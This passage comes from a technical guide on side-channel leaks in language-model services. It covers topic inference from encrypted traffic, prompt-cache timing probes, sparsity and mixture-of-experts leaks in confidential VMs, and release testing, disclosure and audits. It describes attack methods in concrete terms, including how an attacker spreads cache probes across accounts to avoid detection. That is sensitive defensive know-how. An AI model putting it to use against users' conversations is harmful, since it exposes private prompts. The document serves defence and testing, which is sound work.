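Reorganising the agents changes the traffic pattern without removing it, so an attacker who collects new examples can get back to about 86%. That fall therefore does not mean that adding a central planner improves privacy.

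Even if a provider spreads agents across several networks so that no observer sees them all, an observer may still be able to identify the task. In the benchmark, traffic from a single agent revealed the task 66.5% of the time when all the agents talked to one another, and 78.0% of the time with a central planner. With up to four agents visible, accuracy rose to about 84% and 86%, respectively.

The researchers ran all the agents on one small model and recorded their traffic inside the server, before it reached any outside network. Delays and unrelated traffic would probably make the attack harder in practice. The benchmark did not test agents that use different models, which might make the attack easier or harder.

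### Optimisations that leak inside the machine

Some changes matter only if the attacker controls or shares the computer that runs the model. Cloud companies offer confidential virtual machines, which use processor features to keep a customer's data secret even from the cloud company itself. A hospital might run a model in one so that it doesn't have to trust the company with patients' records.

In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) attacked such a set-up from the position of that untrusted company. They targeted an optimisation that exploits sparsity, meaning that many of a model's internal units, called neurons, stay inactive for any given token. The serving software saves time by not reading the data for inactive neurons. The host cannot read the protected memory, but it can learn which parts the software uses. That reveals which neurons were active, and their pattern depends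 on the token.

By watching 100 neurons in the first layer, the researchers recovered both prompts and answers almost perfectly on five models with about seven or eight billion parameters each. The attack slowed the service by only 3.7% to 7.2%. The attacker needed a copy of the model's weights, which is easy to get for an open model, but didn't need an account on the service.

Private fine-tuning gave little protection. Jo and colleagues trained the models further and hid the changes from the attacker, who worked with the original version. By watching 200 neurons, the attacker could still recover the text almost perfectly on four of the five models. The fifth needed 400 neurons and scored 0.91 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the original text from 0 to 1.

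Moving part of the work to another chip had much less predictable effects. In one test, the host could observe only the least active half of the neurons in each layer, as it might if a graphics processor handled the rest. The score fell to 0.03 on one model and 0.90 on another, but stayed at 1 on the other three. A provider that tested only the first model would have concluded that the change stopped the attack.

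Turning the optimisation off stops the leak, but can give up as much as a twofold gain in speed. Jo and colleagues argue more generally that any optimisation whose behaviour depends on the input may leak information about that input. When engineers review a change that makes the software do different work for different prompts, they should ask who could observe the difference.

The same question arises for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many specialised parts, called experts. According to *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026), the list of chosen experts reveals nearly as much as the text. The paper does not cover how an attacker would obtain that list and describes its contribution as mainly theoretical.

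Two other studies show ways to obtain some of this information on the machine itself. *MoEcho* (2025) describes four side channels in ordinary processors and graphics chips that reveal how much work each expert does or the order in which the model uses them. *GATEBLEED* (2025) used a power-saving feature of an Intel processor to identify which of two experts a small test model had chosen, with 100% accuracy. One expert had 24 layers and the other had between 10 and 22, and the leak weakened as the layer counts got closer. It may be much weaker in models whose experts are all the same size.

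These attacks need access to the hardware or a program running on it, so they don't change the result of a network test. However, one customer may still be able to attack another. Jo and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker stole other customers' tokens because a mixture-of-experts model processed the attacker's requests in the same batch as theirs. Separate prompt caches would not necessarily prevent this, so a provider that adopts such a model should check whether one customer's requests can affect how the model handles another's.

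### Hidden reasoning, images and voice

Many models now work through a problem in text that the user never sees, or sees only as a summary. The wait before the visible answer then depends partly on how long the model reasoned, so a network observer could infer something about the difficulty or type of question. Variation in the wait could also hide cache hits, since a tenth of a second saved is hard to detect when the wait varies by several seconds. None of the studies discussed here isolates the effect of hidden reasoning. Testers can measure it on services that let customers set the amount of reasoning, by comparing recordings of the same prompts at the lowest and highest settings.

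When a service accepts images, a network observer can also see the size of each upload. The time a model takes can depend on the image too. *Shape and Substance* (2026) tested vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on two powerful workstations. Some of these models prepare an image differently depending on its proportions, and the total running time was enough to reveal its shape. The attacker in that study was on the same computer as the model. A remote observer might see the same difference in response time, but network delays and other customers' requests could hide it.

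Voice replaces streamed text with streamed sound, so a classifier trained on token lengths would be useless. The information that leaks would depend on how the service encodes the sound. Packet sizes will follow the rhythm of speech if the encoder uses fewer bytes for silence and simple sounds, but a constant number of bytes per second mainly reveals the length of each turn. None of the studies discussed here tested a voice service, and a provider that adds one should treat it as a new route with its own baseline.

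## Running the programme: when to re-test, what to monitor and what should stop a release

A provider can monitor how much information its service leaks by attacking traffic from test accounts. It cannot catch a passive eavesdropper by watching its own systems, because the eavesdropper sends nothing to them. Cache attacks are easier to notice, because the attacker has to send prompts to the service.

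### Signs of cache probing

A customer who tries to guess another customer's text piece by piece sends many prompts with the same beginning and different continuations. Mirage, the cache defence by Yan and Zhang, scores this behaviour for each account and each sensitive beginning. A new continuation adds one point, an exact repeat adds nothing, and by default the score shrinks by 0.5% a second. Flushing the cache doesn't reset the score, because Mirage stores it separately.

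Mirage uses the score to decide when to delay responses, but a provider could also use it as an alarm. If the alarm level were 20, an account that made a new guess every second would trigger the alarm on the 22nd guess. An account that waited a minute between guesses would never score above 4, so it could make 720 guesses unnoticed with a cache that lasts 12 hours. The provider would therefore also need a daily count.

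Harmless software can score highly too, such as a program that sends 100 questions about one contract at once. Before acting on a high score, the provider can check whether the account limits its answers to one token, because a timing attack needs only one. Bursts of long, unrelated prompts are another warning sign, because they push text out of the cache and let an attacker start again.

An attacker with 50 paid accounts can spread the guesses among them, because Mirage pools scores only for anonymous users. Pooling the scores of accounts with the same payment details would help, but counting guesses cannot detect a customer who already has the whole text and sends it once to see whether it is cached. A lack of suspicious activity in the logs is therefore weak evidence that nobody is probing, and the provider still has to test that its caches are separate.

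### Four layers of testing

The tests described so far differ greatly in cost, so a provider can't run all of them every day. One way to divide the work is into four layers:

| Layer | Inputs | Output | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick test at each release | New and current versions, a fixed set of prompts, a small classifier retrained on each version | Change in leakage since the last release | Team that releases the serving software |
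| Full test on a schedule | New traffic from every route, several topics, several newly trained attackers | Precision and recall, with their uncertainty | Security team |
| Test after a new attack appears | The attack's code or description, stored traces, new traffic | Whether earlier results understated the leak | Security team |
| Continuous production checks | Traffic from test accounts, server counters, current settings | Alarm when a countermeasure fails | Operations team |

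The quick test should finish within hours and catch large mistakes, such as a release that drops the padding. Claims about precision on rare topics need far more background traffic, so they require the full test, which takes weeks.

The third layer depends on preparation. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers of Whisper Leak in June 2025, and they list four as having deployed fixes, all between August and October. A provider that keeps its old traces and a working test system could find out within days whether a new attack works on its service, even if the fix takes months.

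The US standards agency NIST uses "continuous" monitoring to mean monitoring often enough to support decisions about risk (Special Publication 800-137, 2011). It advises checking safeguards more often if they change frequently or protect something important. The provider should check padding all the time because any deployment can change a padding setting. Attack methods and models change over months, so a full test every quarter is a reasonable starting point.

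No provider appears to have published an account of running such a programme. Researchers have run the traffic tests and cache audits on commercial services, but mostly once each. Laboratories that test cryptographic devices have more experience of routine leakage testing. The four layers, their owners and the quarterly schedule are proposals, and a provider should adjust them once it has a year of its own results.

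### Changes that should trigger a test

The provider can build the triggers below into its deployment system, which then blocks any release that changes one of these items without a test result.

| Change | What it may alter | Test required |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Length and wording of answers, time saved by a cache hit | Quick test before release and full test soon after; cache timing test if the model's size changed |
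| Tokenizer | Token lengths | Full traffic test; check that common tokens still fit the padding block |
| Decoding method | Number of tokens produced per step | Full traffic test with countermeasures on; check of the largest message |
| Batching rule | Size and spacing of messages | Full traffic test, with separate scores for sizes and times |
| Chip | Speed of every step | Attack on sizes and times; cache timing test, starting with a single account |
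| Gateway | Padding, grouping, response headers, shared accounts | Recording on the user's side; two-account cache test through the gateway |
| Network protocol | Overhead and the way text splits into packets | Full traffic test |
| Reseller | Any of the above | New baseline test and cache test |

McDonald and Bar Or write that batching "needs to be evaluated per provider-LLM", which implies that even a batching change that seems small should be tested.

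Adding a new gateway is a reason to check the response headers, the technical fields that accompany each answer. Gu and colleagues could read the server's own measurement of response time in more than half of the services they audited, often from an undocumented header. Such a header gives a cache attacker timings free of network noise, and the provider can remove it without slowing the service.

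If several changes go out together, one test of the combination is enough if it passes. If it fails, the team has to undo the changes one at a time to find the cause.

### Checking production settings

A countermeasure that passed its test gives no protection if it is switched off in production. For cryptographic hardware, *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation* (Goodwill, Jun and colleagues, 2015) requires the manufacturer to document that the countermeasures activate whenever the device performs a sensitive operation. A language model provider can use four measurements to check that its countermeasures are active on live systems.

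The first measure to monitor is the share of messages that carry padding, counted separately for each route and client version. The team should measure this both at the model server and from test accounts, in case a gateway removes the padding. If a fault affects 1% of responses at random, a team that runs 300 test conversations a day has a 95% chance of seeing it on the first day.

The distribution of message sizes can reveal faults that a counter misses, such as a padding field that is present but always the same length. The correlation between the length of the text in each message and the encrypted size is a simple summary. If token lengths have a standard deviation of 2.5 characters, random padding of 0 to 31 bytes would give a correlation of about 0.26. The correlation would rise to 1 if the padding stopped varying.

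Two test accounts can run the four-request check for cache separation daily on every route that reports cached token counts. The slower timing audit can wait for a trigger or the quarterly test, except on routes that don't report them.

Finally, the provider should measure the share of traffic from customers who have turned padding off, which OpenAI's API allows. It should measure traffic rather than count customers, because one customer may be a popular app that carries the conversations of a million people. The provider can then ask the app's developer whether the bandwidth saved is worth the exposure.

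These checks could create a privacy risk if they store message sizes and times from real conversations, because an eavesdropper wants the same data. The team should keep full traces only from test accounts and store only totals from customers.

### Lessons from cryptographic leakage tests

Makers of smart cards and other cryptographic devices have long had to test for leaks through power consumption. Goodwill and colleagues wanted a test that a laboratory could finish in a few hours without mastering every known attack. They record the device's power use while it encrypts two sets of data, A and B, and compare the averages at every point in time:

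t = (mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A / n of A + variance of B / n of B)

where n is the number of recordings in each set. The device fails if t goes above 4.5 or below −4.5. At any single point, a device with no leak would do this by chance about once in 100,000 tests.

The same formula could compare traffic on two topics. Suppose messages average 110.0 bytes for one topic and 110.5 for the other, and the averages for individual answers have a standard deviation of 2 bytes. The service fails with 1,000 answers on each topic (t = 5.6) but passes with 500 on each (t = 4.0). A pass is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers also report the smallest leak they would probably have detected.

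Goodwill and colleagues added two safeguards. They advise mixing the two kinds of recording during collection, so that a change in temperature doesn't look like a leak. They also require two independent experiments, and fail a device only if both cross the threshold at the same moment and in the same direction. Their unprotected smart card failed after four minutes of recording, while a device with countermeasures passed after three hours, with no value above 3.94.

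The 2016 edition of ISO/IEC 17825 adopted this test but weakened it. Whitnall and Oswald point out in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825* that the standard allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm at each point in the recording. Even with the repeat experiment, a device without leaks would be more likely than not to fail once its recordings had 600 points.

The standard could also pass devices that leaked. The smallest leaks that Whitnall and Oswald could exploit on three real devices were differences of about 0.04 standard deviations. Reliably detecting a difference that small takes about 32,500 recordings, but the lower of the standard's two security levels required only 10,000. ISO (2024) has since published a second edition, so some of these criticisms may no longer apply.

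A test of averages also misses leaks that change the shape of a distribution without moving its average. *Beyond TVLA* (2026) reports a case in which the t-statistic stayed below its threshold, while a test that compares whole distributions found leakage at three points. In language model traffic, two topics could have the same average message size but a different order of long and short messages, which a neural network could learn and a t-test would miss. The quick release test should therefore include a trained classifier.

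Software developers have had trouble with timing tests for other reasons. Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues (2025), in *SILENT*, cite a survey in which over 60% of developers used no tool to look for timing leaks, often because the tools were hard to use or poorly maintained. They also examine a false alarm in mbedTLS, a widely used encryption library, where an earlier tool had reported a leak that researchers could not find in the code. The tool assumed that measurements were independent, but successive ones were strongly correlated.

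Response times from a language model service are likely to be correlated, since a busy minute slows every request in it. Testers can reduce the problem by mixing the two kinds of request within each minute and treating each minute as one unit in the analysis.

### Keeping false alarms under control

A team that tests 40 endpoints (each one model on one route) every week runs 2,080 tests a year. If nothing has changed and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the team will get about 104 false alarms a year. Investigating them at two working days each would occupy one person for most of the year, and the team would soon start ignoring alarms. If the chance were 0.01%, the team would expect about one false alarm every five years.

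A stricter level needs more data, but less than one might expect. Whitnall and Oswald give a formula for the total number of recordings a t-test needs:

N = 4 × (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here d is the size of the leak in standard deviations, z₁ depends on the accepted rate of false alarms, and z₂ depends on the accepted rate of missed leaks. The table applies the formula to a classifier's scores for target and background traffic, with d = 0.2 and a 5% chance of missing the leak. With a leak of that size, the classifier ranks a target trace above a background trace about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

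| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms a year | Traces per test |
|---|---|---|
| One test at 5% | 104 | 1,300 |
| One test at 1% | 21 | 1,780 |
| One test at 0.01% | 0.2 | 3,060 |
| One test at 1%, repeated at 1% with new traces | 0.2 | 1,780, plus 21 repeats a year |

The last rule follows the repeat experiment in Goodwill and colleagues' method. It gives the same protection against false alarms as a single strict test and needs about 40% less data. However, it detects a real leak of this size only 90% of the time, because the leak has to show up twice.

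All these numbers are for one comparison per test. If the team checks three topics, each using sizes, times and both together, it makes nine comparisons, and the expected number of false alarms rises from 0.2 to almost two. The simplest remedy is to divide the significance level by nine. Repeated recordings of the same prompt are not independent, so the team will also need more traces than the formula gives.

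Looking at results early causes the same problem. A team watching a live dashboard may stop as soon as the result crosses the threshold, and each extra look is another chance for noise to cross it. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) measured this in *The Price of Peeking*. They used electromagnetic recordings from a chip and labelled them at random, so there was no leak to find. Repeated checks against the 4.5 threshold gave false alarms in 2.7% to 12.9% of runs, compared with 0.0% to 4.7% for a single check at the end.

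The proposed test works like a series of bets and remains valid however often the results are checked. A classifier trained beforehand predicts which of two recordings belongs to which group, and part of an imaginary fortune is staked on the prediction. After each pair, the fortune is multiplied by 1 + λD, where λ is the fraction staked, at most one half, and D runs from −1 for a confident wrong answer to 1 for a confident right one. If there is no leak, the game is fair, and the chance that the fortune ever grows 10,000-fold is at most one in 10,000. With a perfect classifier and the maximum stake, it would grow that much in 23 pairs.

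For weak leaks, this test needed 1.7 to 2.4 times as many recordings as one with a fixed sample size. It detected strong leaks after 2% to 8% of the maximum of 4,096 recordings. That suits production checks, where the team mainly wants to learn quickly that something has broken. However, all the recordings came from one device, and nobody appears to have tried the method on language model traffic.

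The guarantee requires that, without a leak, either order of the two labels is equally likely. Testers can ensure this by randomising the order of each pair of requests with a coin toss. They also need a comparison that should show no difference when the service is healthy. Comparing topics may not qualify, because many services are known to leak topics to some degree even with padding. For a release that should leave the traffic unchanged, testers can instead use the classifier to distinguish the new version's traffic from the current version's. If it succeeds, the team then measures whether the leak has grown.

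A testing system that never raises an alarm may be broken. The team can check this by regularly testing an endpoint with padding turned off, and by running its code on the public benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues to see whether it still gets the expected scores.

### The test budget

A run the size of Whisper Leak's sends up to 21,716 queries to each model. At 300 output tokens per answer, that is about 6.5 million tokens, which would cost about $65 at an illustrative price of $10 per million. The questions are short, so their cost is negligible. If the model also writes 2,700 tokens of hidden reasoning per answer, the total rises to about $650 at the same price.

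The table scales this up to 40 endpoints, without hidden reasoning.

| Activity | Output tokens a year | Cost at $10 per million |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly test of 1,780 traces, with repeats | 1.1 billion | $11,000 |
| Quarterly test the size of Whisper Leak | 1.0 billion | $10,000 |
| Quarterly test with 150,000 background traces | 7.2 billion | $72,000 |

Even the largest of these is affordable for a major provider, which would pay its own computing costs rather than the list price. Time is a bigger constraint. At the pace of the Whisper Leak study, 160 tests with 150,000 background traces each would occupy more than 20 machines all year. Testing protected and unprotected traffic side by side would double the machine time.

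A provider on a smaller budget can reuse background traffic across topics and reserve the largest tests for the routes with the most users or the most sensitive conversations, such as those in a health app.

The cost of a cache audit is calculated differently because almost all its tokens are input. The most thorough version of Gu and colleagues' timing test uses about 34 million prompt tokens, which would cost about $68 at an assumed $2 per million. Gu and colleagues keep the average cost down by running the cheapest version first and stopping at the first clear result.

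### What should stop a release

Some failures should block a release whatever the score. Clear evidence that unrelated customers share a cache for private text is enough, because they should never share one. Missing padding should also block a release if the provider has promised it on that route. In both cases testers know what the correct result is, and the fix is usually a change to a setting.

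The provider needs a limit on topic leakage, and it is safer to set both an absolute limit and one relative to the last release. With only an absolute limit, such as an AUPRC of 80% on a fixed mix of traffic, a service that scores 60% can get much worse before anyone has to act. With only a relative limit of two points per monthly release, the score can rise by 24 points in a year without a single failure. It is also safer to compare each release with a fixed reference version as well as the previous one.

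The relative limit also has to allow for noise. In the Whisper Leak study, scores for two unprotected collections from one model differed by about six points, so comparing this month's score with last month's can't enforce a two-point limit. The team should run the new and current versions at the same time, send each prompt to both in random order, and calculate an interval for the difference between their scores.

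With enough data, an ordinary test will flag a leak too small to matter. SILENT, a method from Dunsche and colleagues, therefore lets the tester set the largest leak to treat as negligible, and raises an alarm only if the data show that the leak exceeds that limit. When they applied it to KyberSlash, a known timing leak of about 20 clock cycles, it flagged the leak with the limit set at one cycle but not at 100 nanoseconds. Experts have defended both limits, and choosing between them requires a judgement about attackers that cannot come from a statistical test.

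To approve a release, the provider should require evidence that the leak is below the limit. A test that raises an alarm only on strong evidence of a leak will pass almost anything if the sample is small enough. With a limit of 80%, an interval from 70% to 76% passes and one from 83% to 88% fails. An interval from 75% to 84% is inconclusive, and the team has to collect more data or treat it as a failure.

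Sometimes a provider will have good reason to release a version that fails the test, such as when it fixes a more dangerous security flaw. Someone outside the release team, such as the head of security, should make that decision in writing. The record should list the affected users and routes, the measured leak, the reason for accepting it and the date the acceptance expires. Ninety days would leave time for a fix and a new full test.

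Existing practice is less formal. Microsoft rated Whisper Leak as a moderate risk and deployed padding. McDonald and Bar Or judged that the remaining leak was probably not a practical risk, but they did not mention a limit set before the measurement. The encryption library OpenSSL offers a better model in one respect, because users can see what its public security policy excludes before they rely on the software. Dunsche and colleagues note that the policy excludes side channels that only a local attacker could exploit.

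If a production check or a newly published attack shows that a version already in use exceeds the limit, the provider should handle it as a security incident. The engineer on duty should be able to restore padding or switch off cache sharing without waiting for approval, because making the service slower or more expensive is easier to reverse than a disclosure.

### Searching for new leaks with language model agents

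Every test so far checks for a leak that somebody has already thought of. In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026), Xu, Wang and colleagues tried to automate the search for unknown leaks. Their system, SCAgent, looks for ways an ordinary iPhone app could detect what the user is doing in other apps.

SCAgent uses one language model to read the system's documentation and propose things to measure, such as free disk space or the time the graphics chip takes to finish a small job. A second model checks whether an app could make each measurement. SCAgent then tries the measurement on a small sample and keeps it if a classifier does at least twice as well as guessing. The first model receives the reasons for any rejections and proposes another batch.

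With Gemini 3 Pro in both roles, the system made 80 proposals and kept 39. It rejected 30 because they revealed too little, 10 because iOS blocked them and one because it was a duplicate. After excluding all channels reported in earlier iPhone studies, Xu and colleagues could still identify with 95.0% accuracy which of 100 apps was open. This is good evidence that agents can find leaks people have missed.

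Given the same instructions, GPT-4o found 34 channels and Grok 3 found 19. (The counts for GPT-4o add up to 70 proposals, although the paper gives the total as 60.) A search that finds no channels may therefore only mean that the agent was not good enough to find them.

Xu and colleagues did not test language model services, so using agents to test them is a proposal. An agent could read the API documentation, release notes and sample responses, then suggest things to observe, such as new header fields, error messages or pauses before a tool starts. Automated measurement would have to confirm each suggestion. SCAgent's rule for keeping a channel would not transfer directly, because guessing is right 50% of the time on a balanced test with two possible answers, so even a perfect classifier would be only twice as accurate as guessing.

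The provider would also need to count every channel the agent proposes as a statistical comparison. If an agent suggested 80 useless channels and the team tested each at the 5% level, about four would look real. Retesting those on new traces would rule out most of them. The agent should work only with test accounts on a separate copy of the service, since probes on the live system could reveal information about real customers. The team can then add any leak that survives retesting to the quick release test, where checking for it takes little effort.

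## Outside testing, disclosure and evidence for customers

Customers rarely see the results of a provider's internal tests. They can run some tests themselves, but otherwise they have to rely on what outside reviewers found, how the provider handled earlier reports and how well it answers questions.

### What outsiders can test

Anyone with an account can record their own traffic, check it for padding and train an attack model on it. With two accounts, they can also test whether the service shares a cache between accounts. These tests use only the tester's own conversations, so they don't require intercepting other people's traffic, which is illegal in many countries. The provider's terms may still limit automated queries.

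An ordinary internet connection is good enough. Zhang, Wu and colleagues saw irregular delays on more than 5% of their connections to live services. They then made their recordings worse by deleting some packets and swapping others. With both kinds of damage set at 5%, their classifier still chose the right one of ten topics at least 73% of the time in every test. (Two of the six rows of results are identical, so one is probably a copying error.)

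Outsiders can also test on a large scale. In 2026 the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake login details for an empty Amazon cloud account. If anyone used the login, the researchers knew which prompt that person had read. At least three providers showed signs of a leak. In November the gateway OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew its zero-data-retention label from 125 endpoints. OpenRouter is now adapting the method for its own regular tests. Fake logins cannot detect traffic analysis, because an eavesdropper who infers a topic never sees the login, but a gateway could run padding and cache checks on its providers in the same way.

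Other tests need the provider's help. Outsiders may have to ask the provider for unprotected traffic to compare with their own. OpenAI is an exception because its API customers can switch padding off.

Outsiders can't see which server, chip or software version handled a request, so if a score changes between tests, they may never learn why. In a cache test, the provider can route requests from both accounts to the same machine so that the probe doesn't miss the stored text.

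An attacker's precision depends on what real users ask about, which only the provider knows. The provider can also collect background traffic much faster. A service with a million conversations a day handles 150,000 in under four hours, while one test machine would need about seven weeks. The provider could run an auditor's classifier on its own systems and report only the number of flags, so that no customer's trace leaves the company.

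### The Whisper Leak disclosure

McDonald and Bar Or began their research in January 2025 and started notifying providers in June, with help from Microsoft's Security Response Center. They sent technical details and demonstrated the attack to companies that asked. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft, the researchers' employer, in October. The researchers delayed publication until November to give willing companies time.

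McDonald and Bar Or write that they notified 28 providers. This may be a slip, because their results cover 28 models on only 11 hosts. They also thank Meta, which hosted none of those models, so they probably contacted at least 12 companies, at most a third of which had announced a fix by November, although Microsoft described the outcome as an "industry-wide response".

Some providers declined to act, and several never replied despite repeated reminders. The paper doesn't name them. The news aggregator Particle News lists Anthropic, Amazon, Google and DeepSeek as lacking fixes and attributes this to Microsoft's researchers. Neither the paper nor Microsoft's announcement contains such a list, so it isn't reliable evidence for customers. The list is also too simple, because a company can protect one product and not another, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues found with Anthropic's and Google's chatbots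 and APIs. Anthropic, Google and Amazon appear to have made no later public statement about Whisper Leak.

Most companies had responded faster, within a month, to the token-length attack in 2024. Weiss and colleagues had found that leak at OpenAI and Microsoft, so both had to deal with a second report about message sizes less than two years after the first.

### Reasons for declining a fix

McDonald and Bar Or mention only "various rationales" for declining. A provider could argue that the practical risk is low, that defences cost too much or that it does not control the network.

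The first argument has some support. An attacker needs access to the network and probably a separate classifier for each model, and nobody has measured precision on real traffic. iTnews, in *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics*, reported no indication that anyone had used Whisper Leak outside the laboratory. But a passive eavesdropper leaves no trace, so a lack of known victims is very weak evidence that nobody has used it. A provider that considers the risk low should be able to show the test that supports that judgement.

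The harm might also go beyond revealing topics. On the podcast, McDonald suggested that token lengths could narrow a password from a billion possibilities to about a hundred. The numbers were only illustrative. An attacker could see the token lengths only if the model repeated the password in its streamed answer, as a coding assistant might when it rewrites a file.

Defences vary in cost, and McDonald called random padding "extremely cheap". Padding each message by 0 to 31 bytes adds an average of 4.65 kilobytes to an answer of 300 messages. For a billion answers, that comes to 4.65 terabytes, or about $230 at an illustrative price of five cents per gigabyte. Compatibility is a better objection than cost because some customers' software may not handle the extra field, but those customers could switch the padding off.

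McDonald recommends combining padding with batches of about ten tokens, which he expects users of today's fast models not to notice. Overhead is a bigger problem for packet injection, which can triple the traffic, and for sending at a constant rate.

A provider can't stop a government or an internet company from recording packets, but it controls the size and timing of the messages its servers send. Users have little control over either. Microsoft suggests using a VPN, which hides the service's address from the local network but usually leaves much of the size and timing pattern intact. The VPN company can also still observe the traffic. A provider has less control over apps that other companies build on its API. If an app's own server removes the padding, only the app's developer can restore it.

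### Advisories for open-source software

Companies that run models themselves can learn about some leaks from public security advisories. In May 2025 the developers of vLLM, the open-source serving program, published an advisory on the timing leak from its prompt cache. The leak affects versions before 0.9.0, according to OpenCVE's *vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (2025). OSV (2025), a database of flaws in open-source software, reports that a match of eight tokens was enough to distinguish cache hits from misses with an AUC of 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

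Despite this, the flaw has a severity score of only 2.6 out of 10. The scoring system rates the attack as difficult and the loss of confidentiality as limited. The score also reflects that the attacker needs an account and that another user has to act first. It does not depend on how private the cached prompts are or how many customers share the cache. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46570 vllm* (2025) also rates the flaw as low severity. A company that deals only with high-severity flaws would therefore ignore this one, even if it served hundreds of competing businesses from one cache.

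The patched version lets an operator attach a secret value, called a salt, to each request, so that only requests with the same salt share cached text. Installing it is not enough, because operators have to use this option themselves. They should then check that it works.

Customers of a hosted service may not get an advisory. McDonald and Bar Or cite, for OpenAI's padding, a change to the company's Python library whose title mentions GPT-5 and "new api features". A customer who skimmed the titles would not have known that the change included a security fix.

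### Outside reviews of private AI services

Some providers promise that even their own staff cannot read users' prompts. They run the model on protected hardware, which can issue an attestation, a signed certificate of the software it is running. Google calls its version Private AI Compute, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was also testing private inference.

Google hired the security company NCC Group to review its system in 2025. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes 100 person-days of work by ten consultants. The consultants found a timing side channel in the relay that hides users' network addresses. It might let an attacker identify a user under certain conditions, but they rated its exploitability as low.

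Google replied that traffic from its many simultaneous users makes it difficult to link a request to a person. It gave no measurements to support this and announced no specific fix. Other users' traffic adds less noise when few people are using the service, and an attacker may be able to average the noise out over many requests. A test at the quietest time of day would be more convincing than Google's general argument.

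The review is useful evidence about rogue employees, its main concern. Its stated scope does not include inferring topics from the size and timing of encrypted answers, so the review is not evidence about Whisper Leak. The scope also excludes the phone apps and the underlying AMD-based platform.

*OpenPcc* (2026) describes Google's privacy claims for the system as difficult to verify because the code is closed and outsiders cannot inspect the finished program. Google publishes digital fingerprints of its programs, which can reveal that a program has changed but not what it does. The company plans to allow more inspection, commission further audits and include the system in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

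Attestation does not rule out side channels. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues report in *TDXRay* that most services of this kind exclude leaks through the processor's internal behaviour from the attacks they promise to resist. Protected hardware also does not by itself change the size or timing of streamed messages, so someone observing the network remains a threat.

Smaller private services have had less professional scrutiny. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, found only one professional audit of the software they use and knew of no bug bounty that covered them. Volunteers do most of the checking. Four volunteer reviews of the same code, including one by Miller, missed a flaw in the encryption of a service called Venice.

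Volunteers did spot part of the problem at another provider, NEAR AI, noting in August 2026 that some administrative controls had no password. In November an attacker got through the software that shielded those controls and ran malicious code. These were not side-channel attacks, but they are a good reason to ask what each review covered and whether the provider fixed the problems found, as well as how many reviews there were.

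### Legal duties to test

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to protect personal data with measures appropriate to the risk. Under Article 32(1)(d), these include, where appropriate, a process for "regularly testing, assessing and evaluating the effectiveness" of those measures. The duty applies to the organisation that decides how to use the data and to any company that processes the data for it. If a hospital sends patients' questions to a model provider, both would usually have to comply.

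Article 32 of the GDPR requires organisations to consider the risk of unauthorised disclosure of data they transmit. The topic of a conversation, linked to a network address, could reveal someone's health or political opinions, which the GDPR treats as especially sensitive. However, Article 32 does not mention side channels, set a timetable for testing or require anyone to publish results. Organisations can also take cost and the state of the art into account, so they do not have to remove every leak.

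A provider that handles many such conversations would therefore find it hard to justify leaving traffic analysis out of its regular tests, or to call random padding impractical now that several large providers use it. The case for testing is weaker for a service that only suggests recipes.

Article 28 requires a company that processes personal data for business customers to give them the information needed to demonstrate compliance and to allow audits. A person using a chatbot at home has no equivalent right to audit it.

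Other laws contain similar duties. In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule requires healthcare organisations and their contractors to evaluate their security periodically, including after operational changes that affect electronic health records. A new model or gateway could count. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires cloud providers and other covered companies to have procedures for assessing whether their security measures work. Neither law specifically requires a traffic-analysis test.

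### Questions to ask a provider

Customers may already find answers to some of these questions in the provider's system cards and security reports. They should ask about the product and route they use.

| Question | What an adequate answer contains |
|---|---|
| Which attackers and routes have you tested? | Separate results for a network observer and a fellow customer, on the customer's own route, including any gateway or reseller |
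| When did you last test, and what has changed since? | Dates, the model version, later changes to the model or serving software, and the date of the next test |
| Does every message we receive carry padding? | The type and range of padding, the server that adds it, who can switch it off, and the measured share of messages that carry it |
| How well does an attack work with your defences on? | Precision and recall with their uncertainty, for an attacker trained on protected traffic, and the number of background traces |
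| Who shares a prompt cache with us? | The exact boundary, such as a workspace or organisation, and the date and result of a two-account test |
| What did you do about Whisper Leak? | The date of the fix, or test results that support the decision not to make one |
| Who outside the company has checked your work? | The reviewer, the time spent, what the review excluded and which findings remain open |
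| If you use protected hardware, which side channels do you exclude? | A written list, with the other measures that protect against each one |
| How will you tell us if a defence fails? | A deadline in the contract and a named contact |

A provider may reply that it uses the latest encryption or knows of no attacks. Neither reply answers these questions.

If the provider has no better answer, the customer can record a few hundred of their own conversations and run the two-account cache check. They can also turn off streaming wherever nobody is waiting to read the response. Bar Or gives the example of software that indexes files or labels pictures, which can wait for the whole response without making the product worse.
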